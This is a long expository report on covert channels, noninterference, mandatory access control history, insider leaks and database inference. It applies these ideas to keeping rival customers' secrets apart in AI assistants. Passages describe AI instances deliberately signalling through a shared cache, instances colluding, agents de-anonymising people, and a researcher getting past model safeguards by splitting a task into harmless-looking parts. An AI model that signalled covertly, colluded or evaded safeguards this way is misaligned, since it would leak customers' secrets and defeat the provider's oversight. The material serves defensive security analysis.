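Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a path that nobody intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the machine's load. One of the two kinds the Orange Book describes is the storage channel, in which one program changes something that another can detect. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, from the developers of an early shared operating system, gives the classic example of a program that fills up a resource the whole system uses, such as a table. A program with a lower clearance can tell whether the table is full. If "full" means 1 and "not full" means 0, the first program can send a secret one bit at a time. Neither program breaks the rules on reading and writing, because the fullness of the table has no label.

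In a timing channel, one program affects how quickly another gets a response. The shared cache that could reveal B's bid form is an example, though there B's instance leaked the price by accident. An instance could also signal deliberately through the cache, by processing an agreed piece of text to send a 1 and doing nothing to send a 0. An instance working for A would then submit the same text and read a quick response as a 1.

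Other users' activity makes such signals unreliable, but Lampson noted that suitable coding can get a message through as long as the effect isn't zero. The remaining defence is to make the channel slow. The Orange Book's limits are looser than they look. A channel running at one bit per second carries 10.8 kilobytes a day, enough for about 1,800 words of plain English.

| Channel's maximum rate | Orange Book's guidance | Capacity per day | Time to send one of 1,000 prices (10 bits) |
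|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Above this, systems should be able to record its use where possible | 1.08 kilobytes | 100 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Below this, acceptable in most settings | 10.8 kilobytes | 10 seconds |
| 100 bits per second | Above this, "high" | 1.08 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |

The upper figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and the Department of Defense didn't think a system should be called secure if it could leak secrets that fast. It accepted the slower channels because removing them can be very expensive, and slowing a channel down often slows the machine for everyone else.

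These limits protect long documents better than they protect the facts that give someone a strategic advantage, which can be very short. The answers of all 40 hauliers, recorded as "delay" or "don't delay", fit into 40 bits and would take 40 seconds to send at the acceptable rate. A provider also runs many instances at once. A thousand of them, each with its own one-bit-per-second channel, could together send 10.8 megabytes a day. A limit for an assistant would therefore have to cover the combined rate of all the instances that could work together, and it would have to be much lower for the most sensitive facts.

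### Noninterference

A list of known channels can't rule out others. Researchers therefore looked for a definition of security that covers every channel, including ones nobody has thought of. Millen (1987) describes the idea behind several such definitions, which is that information has flowed between two users if one can deduce anything about the other's inputs from the outputs they see.

Goguen and Meseguer made this precise with "noninterference". One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Rushby's 1992 version treats the computer as a machine that starts in state *s*₀ and changes state with each action. Let *α* be any sequence of past actions by all users, and let *a* be the next action, taken by a user called dom(*a*). The function "purge" deletes from *α* every action by someone who isn't allowed to affect that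 user. The system is secure if, for every *α* and *a*,

output(run(*s*₀, *α*), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(*α*, dom(*a*))), *a*),

where "run" gives the state that the machine reaches after a sequence of actions.

In the tender, suppose B uploads its bid of 90, A uploads its costs, and A then asks what to bid. Purging removes B's upload and leaves A's. The assistant passes the test for this sequence only if A gets the same advice with and without B's upload. If it recommends 89 when B has used it and 70 when B hasn't, information from B has reached A, whatever route it took.

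Nobody can try every possible sequence of actions, but Rushby shows how to prove the result by checking single steps. It is enough to show that three conditions hold for A, and likewise for every other user. First, if two states of the machine look the same to A, A's next action must produce the same output in both. Second, any single action taken in both states must leave them looking the same to A. Third, an action by B must not change how the machine looks to A. Engineers can check these conditions for a small program with well-defined actions. For an assistant, they would check the software that decides what enters each instance's context. If that software keeps B's text out of A's instance, they don't need to understand how the model reasons.

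Noninterference is a stronger guarantee than the Bell–LaPadula rules provide. Bell and LaPadula didn't formally define reading and writing, and Rushby notes that a system can satisfy such rules as written while being obviously insecure. But a noninterference proof covers only what it defines as output. If that includes the text of a reply but not its timing, a system can pass even though its shared cache leaks information through timing. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, the test would also have to compare the probabilities of A's possible replies rather than the replies themselves.

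The basic definition doesn't allow trusted release either. The message "you have lost" depends on B's bid, so a tender system that sent it to A would not meet the definition. Rushby adopts a variant by Haigh and Young, in which the effects an action may have depend on what happened after it. B's bid may affect what A sees only if the downgrader acted in between.

Collusion without communication also passes the test. If two instances of the same model separately advise rival suppliers A and B to bid high, the advice to A doesn't depend on anything B has done, but the buyer still overpays.

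Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach doesn't address people who deduce protected facts from information they are allowed to see. An analyst cleared for all 40 hauliers could do this. Designers of classified databases had to deal with this problem separately.

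## How mandatory access control fared in classified systems

By the mid-1970s the US Department of Defense had rules for labelled systems but hardly any computers that enforced them. The Air Force badly needed such computers. Its Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo but occasionally had to keep a mission secret, and it wanted cleared and uncleared staff to share one computer. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), a panel of experts estimated in 1972 that lacking such machines cost $100 million a year. The panel also described the core of a solution, a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt to read or write, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse completely.

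The department first paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to grade the products that computer companies sold to everyone, expecting the companies to compete for the higher grades.

### The Orange Book's results

The Orange Book, which first appeared in 1983, defined the grades. The table shows how many evaluations ended in each one, using Lipner's figures.

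| Class | Main requirement | Completed evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Owners decide who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | The same, with records of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the model | 4 |

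These 76 evaluations include repeats for new versions of the same product. Staff at the government's evaluation centre called B1 "training wheels" because they expected companies to move quickly to the higher classes, but few did. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or above.

Earning A1, the highest security grade, took years. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network. Its developers began work in 1984, and it received an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. The computer maker DEC conceived a secure core for its VAX machines in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984, but didn't begin full customer trials until late 1989.

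Even A1 didn't require proof that the finished program matched its design. In the early 1980s, a trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, one person would have needed 33 to 100 years to verify the almost 50,000 statements in DEC's core, assuming each statement took as long as one line. Some researchers thought proving the design alone was worthless. Others replied that most of the benefit came from finding flaws in the design before anyone built it.

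Companies and evaluators also disagreed about what the book meant. The department's draft had named IBM's RACF as a candidate for C2, but RACF received only C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. For the lower grades, evaluators demanded design documents that the book didn't require, so companies hired people to write documents that their programmers never used. In an online discussion in 1988, one evaluator defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant.

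### Why buyers stayed away

By the early 1990s, high-security products were caught in a vicious circle, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Development and evaluation took so long that the products were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Few customers bought them, which raised the cost of each one further. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5% to the market for a B3 product, so the company aimed for B3.

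DEC cancelled its VAX project in 1990. The hardware was old by then, the product didn't support Ethernet (the standard office network), and many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations. US export controls would also have hampered sales to allies. Lipner was the manager who made the decision, so he knows this history firsthand but also has a reason to defend the cancellation. MacKenzie and Pottinger also interviewed people who thought there were enough potential users.

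Government departments asked for strong security when inviting bids, then waived or weakened the requirement. Under a 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92", agencies that handled national security information were to use C2 systems, but C2 doesn't include mandatory access control. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records than about secrecy, and they had no equivalent of military clearances.

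The systems were also frustrating to use. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) includes recollections from several people who had built them. Lipner gives the example of a user who receives a secret message and wants to send an unclassified reply. The reply may contain nothing secret, but the rule against writing to a lower classification level blocks it until the user takes extra steps to declassify it. The Naval Research Laboratory found that an e-mail system built on these rules was almost unusable. Another contributor, Tom Van Vleck, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), which ran the evaluation centre, changed the rules on one of its own machines in ways that were "probably 'illegal'".

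None of this shows that labelled systems leaked. Lipner does report that evaluated products held up no better under attack than others once people began hunting for flaws in the late 1990s. But most evaluated products had low grades, so their record is weak evidence about systems like SCOMP. Lipner concludes that mandatory access control was a "blind alley", and the sales figures support that conclusion for the commercial market of the time.

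### Separate networks and guarded gateways

As computers became cheaper, agencies found it easier to buy one for each secrecy level than to make one machine keep the levels separate. They now run most networks "system high", which means every user is cleared for everything on the network. SIPRNet carries US information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret information. Both can use mostly ordinary commercial equipment. An official who needs both may have two computers on one desk, with a switch that connects a shared keyboard and screen to either.

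Mandatory access control survives at the boundaries between these networks. A guard is a gateway that checks what passes between two levels. Agencies used SCOMP as a mail guard, which let messages go up from a less secret network and stopped mail from coming down. A data diode goes further and lets data travel in only one direction. But the sender then can't tell whether a message arrived, because an acknowledgement would have to travel back from the more secret network, and its timing can act as a covert channel. The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump stores incoming messages in a buffer and partly randomises when it sends acknowledgements, so their timing carries little information.

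Sending information down is harder. An analyst may need to put part of a Top Secret satellite photograph into a Secret report for field commanders. A guard can turn the report into a plain image, which removes hidden text, and keep a copy, but it can't judge whether the photograph reveals too much about the satellite. In Neumann's collection, the security researcher Steven Bellovin argues that engineers are fairly good at building the walls in such systems, but that the doors cause most of the trouble. Bellovin once tried to build a labelled system for sensitive data at AT&T and gave up because it needed guards "all over the place". A security expert at a large company told him that its firewall had about 500 authorised connections and probably another 500 unauthorised ones.

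Connecting networks can also create risks that neither has alone. Suppose one machine is trusted to separate Unclassified from Secret, and another to separate Secret from Top Secret. If an agency joins them at the Secret level, an intruder who breaks through both can carry Top Secret information down to Unclassified, although the agency would never have trusted either machine to separate those two levels. The Orange Book offered limited help because its classes were explicitly for standalone computers, as its contributor Marvin Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*

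A separate network for each classification level doesn't stop people at the same level from reading one another's files. In the tender, the bids of suppliers A and B are equally secret, so a system-high network would let an analyst working for A open B's file. Agencies can divide a network into compartments, but they now usually enforce these with ordinary access lists that administrators can change. An AI provider that copied only the network design would protect its customers' secrets from outsiders but not from other customers.

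### Labels inside phones and servers

Mandatory access control has spread much further in devices that don't use secrecy levels. Android, for example, includes SELinux, an addition to the Linux operating system that the NSA developed. SELinux gives each running program and each file a type, and a table states which types of program may use which types of file. If an attacker takes over the program that plays videos, these rules can stop that program from altering system files. Windows and iOS also use mandatory rules to protect against malicious software. The engineers who build these systems set most of the rules in advance, so ordinary users seldom have to think about labels.

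Bellovin asks in Neumann's collection whether a website that protected its users this way would need "a separate compartment for everyone on the planet". Server companies' use of SELinux suggests a partial answer. Red Hat's version can give each virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others) a pair of labels chosen from 1,024. That allows 523,776 pairs, and separate physical machines can reuse them because each only has to keep apart the customers it is serving at that moment. Bellovin's other objection is harder to answer. The software that logs people in and takes their payments has to deal with everyone, so it must be trustworthy however many compartments there are.

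### Sharing after September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 showed the harm that keeping information separate can do. Early in 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't put them on the government's watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI had not found them when they helped hijack one of the planes. The FBI also failed to connect warnings from its own offices. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that al-Qaeda might be sending people to flight schools. Agents in Minneapolis hadn't seen the memo when they arrested Zacarias Moussaoui the next month because of his behaviour at a flight school.

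In 2004, the 9/11 Commission blamed failures to share intelligence mostly on laws, habits and incentives rather than computer labels. Officials misread legal limits on passing intelligence to criminal investigators, and they risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The commission wanted to replace the culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". Congress then created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and ordered a government-wide system for sharing information about terrorism.

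The commission wanted agencies to be able to search one another's databases, with controls on each piece of data instead of on the whole network. Such controls are much harder to build than a connection between two networks, and agencies often connected their networks without them.

More access didn't guarantee that anyone would connect related information. In December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up a plane over Detroit after his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him. A White House review found that the government had enough information to potentially disrupt the plot, and that analysts could have accessed it but failed to connect it. This weakens the case for giving many people broad access, but not the case for letting a small team or a program search for connections.

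### Three cleared insiders

By May 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied hundreds of thousands of files from SIPRNet and given them to WikiLeaks. They included about 250,000 State Department cables, which the department had made available on the network as part of the drive to share information. None was classified above Secret, and Manning had clearance for all of them. She copied files onto rewritable discs and carried the discs out. Even a strictly labelled system would have let her write to a disc marked "Secret", and it could not have controlled the disc once it left the building.

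The mechanism worked as intended, but the permissions were far too broad for one analyst's job. Someone who read 200 cables a day would need almost three and a half years to get through 250,000, so a limit on volume could have stopped the download without any assessment of which cables mattered. After the leak, the State Department cut SIPRNet's access to its database and the Pentagon restricted the use of removable discs.

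Edward Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor and had been a systems administrator, maintaining computers and other people's accounts. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret files. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that he took 1.5 million files. Others dispute the committee's account. A critic in Common Dreams (2016) called its earlier summary "aggressively dishonest" and objected that the full report was still secret.

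Administrators often have to move files they have no reason to read, so access rules tend to exempt them. In a memo to Congress, the NSA said that Snowden had captured a colleague's password and used it to reach more material, though Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords. If the memo is right, the system also granted access to the wrong person, because it could not verify who was typing the password. The NSA later required two people to be present for some administrators' tasks.

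Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) explains that he needed a JWICS account for this work, and that the account also let him read intelligence reports. According to the FBI, he may have begun posting secrets in an online chat group in February 2022, first as retyped text and later as photographs of documents he had taken home. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

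Teixeira's colleagues raised concerns about him four times. In the summer of 2022 they saw him reading intelligence, and in September they saw him writing on a sticky note while reading it. In October he used apparently secret details to answer questions at a briefing, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again, after two orders to stop. Three people in his unit deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials. On night shifts his crew mainly watched the air conditioning and answered the phone, and nothing controlled what they printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, according to Defense One (2023).

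The Air Force Inspector General found that many staff treated a clearance and an account as permission to read anything on JWICS, a classified network. "Need to know" was supposed to prevent this by limiting people to what their work required. A computer specialist who maintains the machines, for example, doesn't need to read the reports on them. But JWICS largely relied on people to enforce the rule.

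Labels alone might not have been enough to enforce this rule. At a workshop summarised in Lunt (1990), *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, Gary Smith of George Mason University pointed out that many such rules don't fit levels and compartments. For example, a company may let managers see salaries only for the people who report to them. This permission depends on who works for whom, so it changes whenever somebody moves to a new team. Smith wanted a separate mechanism that administrators would control and that users couldn't override by passing on their permissions.

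Manning's leak of the cables also shows how sharing information to prevent one failure can make another more damaging. But the 2001 failures don't justify the access any of the three had. Finding al-Mihdhar required letting a few investigators see a few CIA records, not giving an analyst in Iraq every embassy's cables or a maintenance worker the Pentagon's reports on a war.

### What the record leaves out

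All three leaks became known because the documents appeared in public. Someone who uses secrets for private advantage has a strong reason to keep quiet. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first sold secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1979, and the FBI didn't catch him until 2001. A provider that traded on the hauliers' count would be more like Hanssen than Manning, so the famous cases probably make this kind of misuse look rarer and easier to detect than it is.

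Successes are missing too, since agencies rarely announce what a guard has stopped. Lipner mentions informal reports that mandatory access control worked well at an Air Force computing centre in the Pentagon. Programmers cleared for Secret wrote models there, and analysts ran them on Top Secret data. The rules suited this work because programs moved up to the analysts and little had to come back down. A consultancy's work for one client is similar, since everything can stay in that client's compartment, but in a tender the buyer has to tell both suppliers the result.

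No one can calculate from this history how much mandatory access control reduces leaks, because too few organisations used the higher-grade systems, and those that did had unusually careful staff and unusually determined enemies. The evidence on cost and convenience is much better, because companies and users had less reason to keep their complaints secret.

### What carries over to AI instances

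Much of the difficulty of keeping systems separate came from people having to move between them. Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force, recalled logging off a Confidential system, walking across a yard, showing a pass to an armed guard and logging on to a Secret one, more than a dozen times a day. An AI provider can start another instance instead, and can wipe its context when the work is done, which no agency can do to an analyst's memory. Agencies turned to separate networks when computers became cheap, and separate instances cost even less.

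Software can also give an AI instance narrower access than a clearance gives a person. A clearance lasts for years and covers work that nobody has planned yet, which is partly why Teixeira had so much to read. An instance usually starts with a particular task, so the software can give it only the files for that task and remove access afterwards. The software would still need a correct list of who works for whom, so this wouldn't fully solve Smith's problem, but mistakes would expose fewer files for less time.

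An instance can read a customer's file only through software, so the provider can record every passage the instance receives, but detailed recording can slow the system. A prototype database described at Lunt's workshop could run up to 50% slower with every auditing option turned on. The records also have to reach someone who will act on them, as Teixeira's unit showed. A complete record of every session would be a store of all the customers' secrets. The provider's maintenance staff could then have the kind of access that Snowden and Teixeira had, unless they could repair the system without reading the conversations.

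Copying a model makes it easier to check an instance before trusting it. Investigators found troubling information in Teixeira's background check, but he got his clearance anyway, and nobody could test how he would behave with a thousand different secrets. A provider can run that test on a model, using invented bids, and then deploy exact copies, but it can't be sure they will behave the same way with real customers. Every copy will also have any weakness the test misses, so the provider would still need separate compartments to limit what each instance could reveal.

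## Aggregation and inference in classified databases

Compartments control which files a reader may open, but not what the reader can work out from them, so a classified database can enforce every label correctly and still give secrets away. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems*, reviewed two decades of attempts to prevent this. They wrote for the National Computer Security Center, the body behind the Orange Book evaluations, and warned that a system with the higher A1 grade was "just as effective (or ineffective)" here as one graded B1.

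Better enforcement doesn't prevent inference, because the reader breaks no rule by combining facts they are allowed to see. Unlike a covert channel, inference doesn't require a program that has read the secret, which may not even be in the database.

### Degrees of inference

Researchers at SRI International classified inferences by how strongly the facts a reader is allowed to see support the secret. In a deductive inference, the facts prove the secret. In an abductive one, they would prove it if the reader also assumed something the database doesn't state. In a probabilistic one, they raise its probability above an acceptable limit.

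If a database of past tenders states supplier B's pricing rule, any reader can deduce B's cost from its bid. If the rule is missing, a reader can reach the same figure by assuming the rule, which is an abductive inference. The hauliers' questions support a probabilistic inference, because one firm's question makes a slump seem somewhat more likely. Whether that is a breach depends on where someone has set the limit.

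Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure that covers all of these cases. If H(*y*) is a reader's uncertainty about a secret *y*, and Hₓ(*y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the reader knows *x*, then

INFER(*x* → *y*) = (H(*y*) − Hₓ(*y*)) / H(*y*).

The result is 0 if knowing *x* removes none of the uncertainty about *y*, and 1 if it removes all of it. With the probabilities assumed earlier for the hauliers, knowing whether one firm asked removes about 9% of the uncertainty about a slump, on average. Knowing this for all 40 firms removes about 98%, if they decide independently.

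Denning and Morgenstern pointed out that the remaining uncertainty in their measure is usually impossible to calculate, and that the formula doesn't account for how much work an inference takes. By this measure, most encrypted messages reveal their contents, because a reader could in principle try every key. Many secrets that were never encrypted have stayed secret because inferring them took too much work, and language models can now do much of that work.

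### Sensitive links and sensitive quantities

An aggregation problem arises when officials consider a collection more sensitive than anything in it. In data association, the sensitive part is a link between facts. A list of employees and a list of salaries may both be harmless, while the pairing of one employee with one salary is sensitive. The fact that a company works for a government agency may be secret even if both are well known.

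Labelled databases can protect such links well. Ashby and colleagues describe a fictional contractor that wants to hide which client sponsors which project. The designer puts projects in one table, clients in another, and the pairings in a third with a higher label. The ordinary rule against reading up protects the third table. An AI provider could separate account names from conversations in the same way, so that staff who analyse conversations can't open the table that links them to accounts.

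This works only if no other route connects the two facts. If the project table gives a building site and the client table gives office addresses, a reader may be able to match them by town. SRI's design tool, DISSECT, searched for facts connected by two routes with different labels, and could suggest which columns to label higher with the least disruption.

Redesigning the data in this way has limits. Nobody can reclassify a fact that is already public, and raising one label may create a new inference path elsewhere. Choosing the labels is also hard. For one common kind of dependency between facts, blocking the inferences while hiding as little as possible is NP-complete, so finding an exact answer for a large database may take impractically long.

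Cardinal aggregation is harder to control because there is no single link to hide. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, since staff need to give out their numbers, but the complete book is classified. Ashby and colleagues ask what this rule is meant to protect. It could be the total number of staff, the size of one department or the names of people with special skills, and each would need a different limit.

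For example, two readers could estimate the total number of staff long before they had a complete copy. If each obtains 100 entries at random and they find ten names in common, the book has roughly 1,000 entries (100 × 100 / 10). A limit meant to hide a department of eight linguists would have to take effect much earlier.

The Army's troop list raises the same difficulty. Information about each unit is unclassified, but the list as a whole is classified, presumably to hide how well the Army could fight. The combat units alone would reveal that, and a reader might also be able to estimate it by counting communications units. Reports of failed circuits in a communications network are another example. An attacker learns little from one or two failures, but could learn from a full list that a single surviving cable now carries all the traffic.

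In all of these cases, people couldn't do their jobs if every item were secret. Ashby and colleagues traced most cardinal aggregation rules to this conflict between secrecy and efficient work, especially with outside organisations. They thought the methods of the time could solve data association, but that enforcing cardinal aggregation rules was still a research issue. They also cited the computer scientist Catherine Meadows's view that such rules are fundamentally unsound. Their own analysis gives good reason to agree. A rule that classifies the whole but releases the parts creates a new weakness, because readers may assemble the whole unnoticed.

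The Brewer–Nash rule doesn't fill this gap, because it has no notion of a collection that becomes more sensitive as it grows.

### Classification by compilation

In the US, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that itself qualifies for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. An order from 1995 contained the same rule. The 1982 order before it was vaguer and required officials to consider the harm a disclosure could do in the context of other information.

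The two conditions are useful because whoever applies them must state what the collection reveals. A telephone book, for example, wouldn't qualify as secret merely because it is long. If an AI provider adopted a similar test for commercial secrets, the count of hauliers' questions would probably meet it. But the order only covers when officials may label a compilation, and it doesn't stop readers from compiling their own from items they can freely obtain.

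### Limiting what each reader obtains

One way to keep readers from assembling a sensitive collection is to divide the items into blocks and limit how many blocks each reader may open. In an example from Ashby and colleagues, 1,000 items are split into ten blocks of 100, and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive, so each reader may open only three blocks. A reader then can't see the other 70% of the items, even if they need only one of them. Four readers who cooperate can still cover all ten blocks.

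Another option is to classify the whole collection and release entries one at a time, as a telephone operator gives out numbers to callers. This works while requests are few enough for someone to consider each one. Designers can also keep some entries permanently secret, which works even if readers cooperate. But to ensure that uncleared readers could never pool more than 100 entries from a directory of 1,000, the designers would have to keep 900 secret.

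Marks, Motro and Jajodia proposed a more flexible method, based on counting, in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*. For each sensitive set of entries, the database stores the maximum number that any reader may obtain and the number that each reader already has. It refuses any query that would take a reader over the limit, and counts each entry only once per reader.

A reader can get round a simple version of this. In one example from Marks and colleagues, the protected group in a ten-person phonebook is the people in room 307 of building 1. Instead of asking for that room, the reader asks for everyone in building 1, which gives five names, and then for the people in the building's other two occupied rooms, which gives three. The two remaining names are the people in room 307. Marks and colleagues therefore count against the reader any answer that contains names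 and could include someone in the protected group. They argue that this completely protects the group against one reader's queries, as long as the data doesn't change. This protection fails if the agency has to publish a list of everyone in building 1. They also concede that several readers can still pool what each has obtained.

AI instances make this kind of pooling routine. Suppose a directory has 1,000 entries and a limit of 100 per reader. A company wants an up-to-date contact list, so its coordinating agent starts 50 instances and divides the directory among them, 20 entries each. Together they obtain all 50 × 20 = 1,000 entries, although each uses only a fifth of its limit. If each instance instead picked its 20 entries at random, together they would still obtain about 1,000 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) ≈ 636 different entries.

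The result depends on what the database counts as a reader.

| What the limit applies to | What the 50 instances obtain |
|---|---|
| Each instance | All 1,000 entries |
| Each account, with all 50 instances on one account | 100 entries, used up by the first five instances |
| Each account, with five instances on each of ten accounts | All 1,000 entries |
| All readers together | 100 entries, after which nobody can look up a new one |

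Ideally the limit would apply to whoever receives the combined result. The provider can often identify that recipient when the instances share a memory, a coordinator or a billing account, but this is much harder when separate customers compare answers by e-mail. Yip and Levitt's *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System* describes checking the combined queries of any two users suspected of cooperating. An assistant with two million business customers has about two trillion possible pairs, and many more larger groups, so its provider would need a reason to suspect particular customers before checking them.

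### Inference controllers

A limit on quantity doesn't stop a reader who can infer a secret from two or three facts. Researchers therefore designed inference controllers, programs between the reader and the database that try to predict what each answer would reveal. One from MITRE checked each query against security rules, the records the reader had already fetched and stored knowledge about the outside world. It then altered the query or removed part of the answer. LOCK Data Views, a project built on a system intended for an A1 grade, kept a history of the files used to answer uncleared readers. Once those readers had seen enough to infer a secret, it raised the label on the next result. Ford Aerospace planned a controller that would estimate the probability of each inference, but the research ended with an outline design.

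A controller has to examine the actual data because a database's design doesn't show every pattern in its contents. Suppose a query that names no one reveals that everyone on a corridor has a degree in Russian. A reader who then learns that Smith works on that corridor knows what Smith studied. No designer could have predicted this pattern, since it would no longer hold if a colleague with a chemistry degree joined.

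Yip and Levitt built a prototype that applied six rules for inferences of this kind to each user's queries and the records returned. They say this approach inevitably takes a lot of computation. It performed better when queries returned little data from a large database, so it could work for an assistant that looks up single facts but would work much less well for one that reads whole folders for every task.

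Refusals can also leak information. If a controller refuses only when an answer would complete a secret, the reader can infer from a refusal that they are close to it. A plausible but false answer may then be safer.

### Cover stories

A database can hold several versions of one record, each with its own classification label, and show readers the version that matches their clearance, which researchers call polyinstantiation. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996) illustrate it with a flight whose top-secret cargo is debris from an alien spacecraft. Ground staff with only a secret clearance see "weather balloon debris" instead. They may watch the loading and learn the cargo's size and weight, so a blank entry would make them curious.

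Polyinstantiation also solves a problem with updates. Suppose someone with a low clearance tries to enter a cargo for a flight that already has a secret one. Overwriting the entry would destroy the secret data, while refusing the update would reveal that secret data exists. The database can avoid both problems by keeping both versions. But people with different clearances then get different answers about the same flight, and sometimes no single version is correct in every field.

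*Inference and Cover Stories*, an article from the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes two ways a cover story can fail. In one example, the database lists a reconnaissance flight as a delivery of medical supplies, but other unclassified tables give the pilot's name, the pilot's organisation and the kind of mission that organisation flies. A reader who connects these facts can work out the flight's real purpose without using the cover story.

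In the other example, the cover story itself includes information that helps reveal the secret. An office specialises in Russian, but uncleared readers see its specialty as just "language", along with its real telephone number. They can look up the number in the phonebook, find the people who share it and check what those people studied. A false number would prevent this, but then anyone who needed to call the office couldn't use it.

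An AI assistant has even less room to use cover stories. If supplier A asks whether its rival, supplier B, is using the same assistant to bid, a false "no" would deceive a paying customer who may set a price based on it. A could also ask from several accounts and look for contradictions. It is better to give every customer the same true answer. An instance that has no access to other customers' sessions can say so, whether or not B is a customer.

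### Knowledge from outside the database

All of these defences must assume something about what the reader already knows. Many researchers assumed that the database contains both the secret and the facts that reveal it, which they called a "closed-world assumption". But real readers also have common sense, professional knowledge and access to the news. For example, a check of an agency's directory might find nothing sensitive in the names of 15 people at a new office, but a reader who recognises several of them from papers on submarine sonar can guess what the office does.

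The database can't record what readers learn elsewhere, so it can't identify which fact will be the last one they need to infer classified information. Ashby and colleagues report that this makes a general solution to the inference problem impossible.

Donald Marks found a partial solution for databases that hold both the permitted facts and the secret. The database checks whether every record with the permitted feature also has the secret one. If so, it treats the permitted feature as revealing the secret, whatever outside knowledge connects the two. This produces false alarms, since some patterns are coincidences, and it misses patterns with exceptions, such as one that holds in nine cases out of ten. It can't help when the secret isn't stored, as with the slump in freight, which isn't in any haulier's file because nobody has recorded it yet.

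### Language models as readers

A language model brings outside knowledge to everything it reads, because it has learned from a large part of the public web and can often search for the rest. Re-identification experiments test how much this knowledge matters. Removing names from records is a way to control data association by separating each record from the person it describes.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave an AI agent a few of a person's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. With only two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and 56.0% or 60.2% for the specially designed method from 2008, depending on its settings. With four or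 more ratings, all of them succeeded at least 90% of the time. The larger change is that the attack now takes less effort, because the agents needed only general instructions in plain English.

They also gave an agent with web access 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006. They had excluded histories in which users searched for their own names, and chose ones with repeated searches related to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In a separate set of 20 invented cases, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16, although the task didn't ask it to identify anyone. Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced such identifications, but also made the agents worse at their tasks.

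Such searches are cheap. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, the agent correctly named 226 users and wrongly named 25, for $1 to $4 per profile. These results probably overstate the risk to most forum users, since people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide their identities.

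Interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 more closely resemble an assistant's chat logs. An AI interviewer had asked 125 scientists about their use of AI, and Anthropic removed some details to protect them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the search into tasks that each looked harmless. Lermen and colleagues, who didn't split the task, believe their agent correctly identified nine of 33 scientists and misidentified two, though nobody can fully verify the matches. The agent refused or gave no name in the other 22 cases.

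Both teams read interviews in which scientists described their own research, and such interviews reveal more than most conversations. But users with valuable secrets often describe their work this way, so keeping account names in a separate, labelled table would do little to hide who those users are.

### Combining harmless answers

Companies increasingly give different AI agents access to different records, much as agencies divide information between offices. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether an attacker could combine the agents' answers to learn what was meant to stay separate. In one scenario, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. No single answer reveals that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol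 test, but an attacker who questions each agent in turn can work it out.

The 119 scenarios include harmless combinations as well as sensitive ones, so a defence can't score well by refusing everything. The attacker, an agent running on Qwen3-32B, started with a correct plan of what to ask, so the results are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary attack. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of sensitive cases in which the attacker failed completely, followed by the percentage of harmless cases in which the questioner got the right result.

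| What the defending agents used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
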